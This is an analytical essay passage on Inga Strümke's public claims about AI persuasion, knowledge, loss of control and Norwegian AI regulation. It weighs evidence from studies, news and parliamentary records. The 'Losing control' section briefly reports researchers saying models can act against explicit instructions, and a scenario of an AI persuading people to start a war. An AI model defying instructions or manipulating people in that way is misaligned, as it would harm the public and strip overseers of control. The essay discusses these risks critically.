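The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

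This is the loss of friction that Strümke describes. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the median in the first experiment, would cost about £33 in wages. A program can hold thousands of such conversations at once for far less.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

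People also had to agree to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

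AI has therefore made it easier to produce messages, but not to get people to listen to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI. That counts against a strong version of Strümke's warning, but less against her 2024 description of Russian propaganda as a flood of conflicting information that makes people fed up and passive. Neither experiment measured whether people give up on politics.

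The experiments don't test her claim about a shared picture of the world either. One objection to that claim is that for much of the twentieth century most Norwegian newspapers were tied to a political party, so a Labour family and a Conservative family read different accounts of the same events. But both families listened to the same state broadcaster and could buy each other's paper, whereas people today have no similar way to read a neighbour's personalised feed.

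The evidence does not support Strümke's own example. She said that many political accounts on X became inactive when Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres. The drones hit three centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian search company, between 9 and 11 October, and a chart from the internet company Cloudflare then showed a collapse in bot activity from Yandex's network. Fornusek (2026) explains in *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* that those bots were mainly crawlers, which fetch web pages for a search engine and don't post anything. A Polish state centre that monitors disinformation accounts recorded no significant decrease in their activity.

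Others believed it too. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*, Ukraine's president said something similar, and Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. But Fornusek's correction had appeared nine days before Strümke spoke. Even if the accounts had really gone silent, that would only have shown where their operators had their servers, not that the accounts used AI or had persuaded anyone.

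### What knowledge is worth

By July 2026 Strümke considered AI agents far better than most master's students, as she told Trong-Johansen. Two years earlier she had warned that students don't learn much when AI does almost all the work. The combination is a problem for universities. Students working on a master's thesis produce a result and also learn how to get results. If an agent gets a better result in an afternoon, they have less reason to do the work that teaches them.

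Strümke thinks knowledge in people's heads matters more than ever, and there is a good reason for this view. When an AI agent writes a whole analysis, somebody has to judge whether the question was sensible and the data were right, which today's supervisors learned to do as students. People have given up skills before, and few miss working out square roots by hand. Everyone also depends on knowledge that only other people have. But a calculator's user can know that it is reliable without being able to do the sum, whereas an agent's analysis has to be judged by someone who knows the subject. This argument weakens if machines become better at the judging too.

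In the speech she also asked whether knowledge is valuable when someone can use it, or only because people have it. Her example was the mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems.

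Strümke was too sweeping when she told her audience that the proofs were unconfirmed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 percent of the 372 results, about 156, came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Those proofs are therefore valid, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements they prove match the original problems. Mathematicians have to check the other results by reading them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

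A Lean proof separates two parts of her question, whether a theorem is true and why it is true. Once the computer has checked the proof, people can know the theorem is true and use it even if nobody understands why. That may be enough for an engineer, but Strümke went into physics to understand the universe, and such a proof wouldn't give her that understanding. People are also still needed to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which only someone who knows the subject can do.

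### Losing control

Strümke's view of the largest risk is the hardest to determine. The biography for a talk she gave while at PwC, in 2019 or later, opens with "We don't need to worry about a future artificial intelligence going rogue". According to Oslo Big Data Day, the things to worry about were how people share and use data and how they apply their ethics. In 2024 she was still not worried that killer robots would soon take over. Asked whether she was an optimist or a pessimist, she said she was "never in between" and that things could go to hell or turn out really well.

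In September 2026, *KI-advarsel* (Føli, 2026) reported that several of the world's leading AI researchers, and not only the American technology companies, feared that the rapid development of AI could end in catastrophe. Strümke came closest to this warning on 1 October, when Rognsvåg quoted her as saying that most frontier research happens behind closed doors, and that the public learns of it from the companies or from former employees who warn of an existential threat. She used this to argue for independent research and took no position on whether the former employees were right.

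Three weeks later, in the prize speech, she did take a position. She said people built the digital world to simplify, automate and communicate, and have now made a technology that is native to it. She added that it is probably only a matter of time before humans are no longer "master in that house" (translated).

This argument has a gap. Being at home somewhere doesn't put anyone in charge of it, and people still own the computers and can turn them off. She also needs the premise that AI systems will act in ways their owners don't want and can't reliably prevent. Two researchers at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, offer support for it. Nejad (2026), in *Mener KI må behandles som en innsidetrussel*, quotes Johan Vik Mathisen as saying that the models are not predictably controllable and can act against explicit instructions, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.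 His colleague Håvard Tveit Ihle calls the attempt to build models smarter than people "very, very dangerous" (translated).

Strümke may not have changed her mind, since the statements don't strictly contradict each other. People could lose control of the digital world without a machine taking over the world, if software writes most of the software and most of what people read. Her account of the cause has also stayed much the same. In the PwC biography it was how people use data, and in 2026 she said that the technology isn't scary but the system it works in is.

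Still, this is more than a shift of emphasis. In the speech she told her audience to expect to lose some control to AI, which she had told a different audience not to worry about in the earlier text. She also said there may be little room to make mistakes or wait and see. But she has not adopted the view that AI is likely to kill everyone.

Other Norwegians disagree openly about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Forskning.no's *Blir KI vår dommedag?* (2026) contrasts the views of Ludvig Lilleby Johansson, who left a consultancy to found the organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), with those of Ingrid Glad and other AI researchers, none of whom expects that to happen. Glad says she can't imagine how it would. Johansson argues that even though nuclear weapons are not connected to the internet, an AI could persuade people to start a war.

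Failing to imagine a route is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the machine is better at finding routes. But Johansson's scenario relies on persuasion, and the experiments on ordinary voters give only limited support for that. They don't rule it out, since starting a war might take long conversations with a few officials rather than slightly influencing millions of people. Strümke shares his concern about power gathering in a few hands. On extinction, if the strongest models are behind closed doors, as she says, outsiders have equally little basis for repeating the warnings of people who have seen them or for giving the reassurance she gave while at PwC.

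## Regulation, parliament and what Norway can do

### Traffic rules and charging cables

Strümke told Norwegian SciTech News in 2024 that she was "not a fan of regulation for regulation's sake". But she supported the AI Act, partly because Norway needs to work closely with the EU and partly because she wants people to be able to trust AI. Asked what would happen without such rules, she compared AI to traffic in which everyone could drive as fast as they liked for a short time, until something went horribly wrong.

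That is a good argument against having no rules, but Norway already had some. Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, said in a January 2024 debate in the Storting, Norway's parliament, that AI may make fraud easier but doesn't make it less punishable. Norwegian laws on privacy, discrimination and copyright also apply whether or not a computer is involved. The case for the AI Act therefore rests on harms that those laws don't cover or are applied to too late. For example, discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but a rejected applicant rarely learns how a program ranked her, so she has little basis for a complaint. The Act requires the supplier to check and document such a program before selling it.

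Strümke conceded that nothing can stop China or the USA from having laxer rules and perhaps gaining an advantage. But she called it a myth that only the EU regulates AI, since American states already had 58 sets of rules between them. She also expected other countries to follow the EU, as many did with its privacy law, the GDPR, and its standard charging socket, USB-C.

European rules on phone sockets and privacy spread for different reasons. A phone maker saves money by putting the same socket in every phone. Many countries copied the privacy law, but a website can still ask Europeans for consent without asking Americans. Most AI products are more like the website, because a company can switch off a feature in Europe and keep it elsewhere. Rules about how a company trains and tests a model are more likely to spread, since it usually sells the same model everywhere.

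### What the AI Act requires

The Act bans a few uses, including AI that manipulates people's behaviour and, with exceptions for the police, live facial recognition in public places. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as those in health care, education, recruitment and the courts. Companies must disclose when their systems generate or alter images, sound or video. The Act places no special duties on spam filters and spell checkers. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document them and, for the most capable models, to evaluate serious risks.

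"We shouldn't have AI that exploits people's weaknesses," Strümke said in the same interview. The Act bans this only where the weakness is due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and where significant harm is likely. To use the ban against a video service that keeps a depressed user watching, someone would have to show that her depression counts as a disability and that the videos are likely to harm her. The second is hard to prove, as Strümke's own paper on vulnerable users shows.

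The Act became law in the EU in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the EEA agreement. For the AI Act to apply in Norway, it must be included in the agreement and Norway must then pass its own act. In January 2024 Tung wrote to the Storting that the government wanted the AI Act to apply in Norway at the same time as in the EU. Her letter is attached to the Storting committee report *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)*. The government did not send a draft act out for consultation until June 2025, four months after the bans had begun to apply in the EU,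 so it missed its aim for the first set of rules.

### Why one honest developer isn't enough

Even when a law regulates what a company does, an employee may be the only person who knows that the company is breaking it. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) starts with a developer who discovers that her company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting this would make the product perform worse. She tells her managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace her. The example is based on developers who had approached the researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

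Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would lose so much by doing so that they refrain. Society wants ethical AI, while the company wants to make a profit and survive. The developer also wants ethical AI, because she lives in the same society, but keeping her job matters more to her.

This example uses made-up numbers that are not from the paper. The developer values keeping her job at 3 and a society without the discriminatory tool at 2. If she refuses to build it, her employer asks other developers.

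| | Everyone else refuses too | Somebody else agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She refuses | 5 (job, no tool) | 0 (no job, tool exists) |
| She builds it | 3 (job, tool exists) | 3 (job, tool exists) |

If everyone else would refuse, she does best by refusing too, because the employer cannot replace her. But if somebody else would agree, she loses her job by refusing and the tool still gets built. Let *p* be the probability that everyone else refuses. Refusing is worth 5*p* to her on average and building the tool is worth 3, so refusing is better for her only if *p* is above 0.6.

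That is a high bar. Suppose the employer can ask ten other developers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of refusing. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or just under 0.6. She would do slightly better by building the tool, even though nearly all her colleagues are as principled as she is.

Strümke and her co-authors expect little from ethical guidelines because these persuade some developers but don't protect any of them. Putting an ethicist on the team doesn't help much either, because the company employs the ethicist too. Strümke and her co-authors want AI development to become a single profession, with a mandatory licence for everyone who works on medium- or high-risk systems. National associations would keep a register of developers and maintain a code of conduct, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence.

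The licence moves the developer towards the left-hand column of the table, because anyone the employer could hire instead has to follow the same code. It also lowers the value of building the tool, because she could now lose this job and all later ones for doing so.

They take medicine as their model. A doctor can refuse an order to harm a patient and point to a code that the public and every other doctor know. They admit that this doesn't always work, but consider it the best protection in any profession that matters so much to society.

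Companies face the same dilemma, since one that holds back may lose its market to one that doesn't. Strümke and her colleagues argue that the solution has to come from developers, because no company can gain from unethical work if none can find people to do it. They also support legislation, but think that it arrives late, leads companies to look for loopholes, and hinders small firms more than large ones if it is written to forbid everything that could be misused.

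The hardest practical problem is deciding who needs a licence. A country can stop unlicensed doctors from practising there, but a hiring tool can come from anywhere, and its makers may be statisticians, psychologists or hobbyists. The paper acknowledges that an AI professional is hard to define but leaves the problem for others to solve.

A newer problem is that an AI agent could replace a developer who refuses. If an agent can finish the hiring tool, the employer no longer needs ten developers to agree to build it, and one developer's refusal has less effect. The licence could still work if the law required a licensed person to approve the finished system, much as an engineer signs off the drawings for a bridge. That would protect society from a bad tool, but it would protect far fewer jobs than the licence in the paper was meant to.

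The AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI, and does not license developers. Strümke and her co-authors thought roughly this approach would not be enough on its own.

### Advising the Conservatives

In 2023 Strümke joined an expert committee on AI for Høyre, Norway's Conservative Party, which was then in opposition. Paul Chaffey, a former state secretary, led the 17-member committee, which included the technology investor Silvija Seres and four of the party's members of parliament. The committee delivered a memo in the first week of October.

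Høyre discussed the memo internally and based a party report on it, *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* ("The next step for artificial intelligence"). The report states that its proposals do not necessarily match the views of each committee member, and that most of the experts had no ties to the party. It is therefore evidence that Strümke advised Høyre, but not that she agreed with the proposals.

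One of the main proposals is close to Strümke's field. When a public authority automates a decision that matters to someone, Høyre wanted the decision to be explainable and open to checking, and the person to be able to appeal to a human. It also wanted people to have a right to an explanation even when the system can't give one, in which case the authority would need an alternative. If taken seriously, this would keep language models from making such decisions alone. Høyre also wanted a review of which laws were unclear about AI, and an independent advisory council that could later become a supervisory authority for algorithms.

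Six Høyre members then put 20 proposals to the Storting, under the number 8:46 S. The proposals included the council and the review of the laws, but not the demand for explainable decisions. Another proposal was to look into ways of approving AI systems that could do great good but also great harm if they failed. Høyre, the Socialist Left Party and the left-wing party Rødt compared this to the approval of medicines, where a company tests a drug for side effects, the authorities approve it, and the company's liability is then limited. They suggested self-driving cars as a suitable case.

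Høyre's proposal and Strümke's paper both borrow from medicine, but the paper would have the people who build AI licensed, while the proposal would have the product approved. Approval works best when the product stays the same and the tests resemble real use. Self-driving cars meet unusual situations and receive software updates, so the authorities would have to keep checking them after approval, as they do with drugs.

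On 7 March 2024 the committee handling the proposal recommended that the Storting reject all 20 points. Labour and the Centre Party, which governed together, thought the government's work already covered them. The Socialist Left and Rødt liked many of the points but saw no need for a new council, because Norway has had an independent technology board, Teknologirådet, since 2000. The four parties behind the recommendation (Labour, the Centre Party, the Progress Party and the Socialist Left) held 110 of the 169 seats.

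### A moratorium that hardly anyone wanted

In 2023 the Socialist Left had proposed a much stricter measure, an immediate halt to new commercial AI tools in the public sector until there were rules for using them. It also wanted companies to need a licence to collect and use public and personal data.

Stortinget's *Innst. 152 S (2023–2024)* records the other parties' objections. Høyre, the Progress Party and the Liberals said a halt would be irresponsible. They pointed to Drammen hospital, where AI looks for fractures and patients get an answer in minutes instead of hours. The halt would have applied only to new tools, so Drammen could have kept its system, which weakens the example. But hospitals without such a system could not have bought one until the rules were written.

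By the time the Storting debated the matter on 16 January 2024, the Socialist Left had softened its demand, asking that rules be in place before any large-scale rollout. The debate took about 20 minutes and also covered a set of proposals from the Liberals. The Storting rejected the softened version by 87 votes to 12, and then the original proposal by 87 to 8.

A third vote that day is harder to understand. The Socialist Left and the Liberals asked the government to prepare for the AI Act to take effect in Norway at the same time as in the EU. The motion lost by 84 to 16, although Høyre's speaker had just said Norway should aim for roughly that and the government was already working towards it. The timetable slipped, so an instruction from parliament might have been useful.

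The transcript and the two committee reports do not show Strümke speaking at the Storting. Outside experts can address its committees but not the chamber, and the committee that handled Høyre's proposal asked for only written comments. Her documented part in these proposals is the memo.

### Fireworks rules for a nuclear accident

By autumn 2026 the debate had moved from AI hiring tools to AI catastrophe. Mathias Hauglid, a lawyer at the Norwegian firm Wikborg Rein, argues in *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse* (2026) that the AI Act is of no use against catastrophe. He writes that relying on it to prevent an AI apocalypse is like expecting the rules for New Year's rockets to protect people from nuclear accidents. He points out that the Act covers systems that companies put on the market and exempts research and military and national security uses.

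He is right about the exceptions, but the comparison goes a little too far. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the companies people worry about, to assess and reduce serious risks. The main gap is the period before release. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from an internal model, and the Act mostly applies only once a company sells something, which is late for such a model.

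Hauglid doubts that countries will agree to disarm, because the size of the risk is uncertain and the leaders in AI have a lot to gain. Instead he wants each country to promise to pass a law requiring anyone who experiments with the most powerful AI, including the state, to have an effective, documented emergency brake. He admits that nobody yet knows how independent inspectors could oversee a possible superintelligence. The brake also helps only if somebody realizes in time that it is needed.

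None of this refutes Strümke's 2024 case for the AI Act as consumer protection. But it leaves her without a remedy for the worry she raised in October 2026, that humans will lose control of the digital world. An agreement between countries might be one, which raises the question of whether Norway could help bring it about.

### "Norway influences no part"

In the prize speech that Akademikerne published, Strümke said that Norway "influences no part of global AI development" (translated), though she was not ruling out that it could in theory. She said Norwegians would have to find another way to make things go well, by steering themselves in the direction they want as well as protecting themselves.

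A month earlier, Bård Ludvig Thorheim, a Høyre politician who had sat on Chaffey's committee with her, had asked what "little Norway" could do and answered "quite a lot" (translated). In Digi.no's *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* (2026), he called on Norway to start an international effort modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. States and companies would be able to inspect each other's work and would develop an "anti-AI weapon" that could quickly shut down a malicious system.

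Thorheim credits Norway with responsibility for verification under the treaty. This overstates Norway's role, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections, but Norway has done respected work with Britain on how to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads. The example shows that a country without nuclear weapons can help control them. But the treaty had the support of the USA and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI treaty would have to limit what the leading countries do themselves.

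Strümke and Thorheim can both be right, because she described Norway's current role and he described what it could do. Her "no part" is a slight exaggeration, since Norway's oil fund owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia and votes at their annual meetings, though with only a percent or two of the shares it can't decide much. Norway also has electricity that companies want for data centres. Thorheim wants the government to decide more strategically which data centres get it. The government could also attach conditions, although a company that disliked them could build elsewhere.

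The government had begun to act before her speech. In September Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then launched an international appeal for control of AI, whose main points include openness and mutual reporting. Hauglid thinks that competition will limit how much the USA and China are willing to tell each other. The appeal is an attempt to influence AI development, but Strümke's claim holds until a country or company changes its behaviour in response.

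Digi.no's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* reported that the Norwegian government planned to sign a letter of intent with employers and unions on 2 October about the responsible use of AI at work. Three days later, the government announced a new national AI strategy for the first half of 2027. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the current strategy is from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. On 12 October, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the government was also working on an AI safety strategy while researchers warned of cyberattacks and biological threats.

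The government took further steps in November, after the speech. Norway will lead Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027, and digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen chose the safety of the most advanced AI systems as its main focus (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). On 13 November his ministry appointed a group to assess what AI means for fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Jørgenrud (2026) wrote in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that the government is taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to AI that gets completely out of control. The group has eight members, is led by the computer scientist Olav Lysne and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March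 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). That leaves the government time to use them in the new strategy.

Most of this is about protecting Norway or guiding its own use of AI, which fits Strümke's advice better than Thorheim's. Whether it amounts to steering depends on what the government wants to achieve. For 2027, the government has proposed giving 45.1 million kroner, about 8 kroner per inhabitant, to KI Norge, the state's centre for promoting responsible use of AI. Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, writes that he can read what the money is for but finds it harder to understand what it is meant to improve in Norway.
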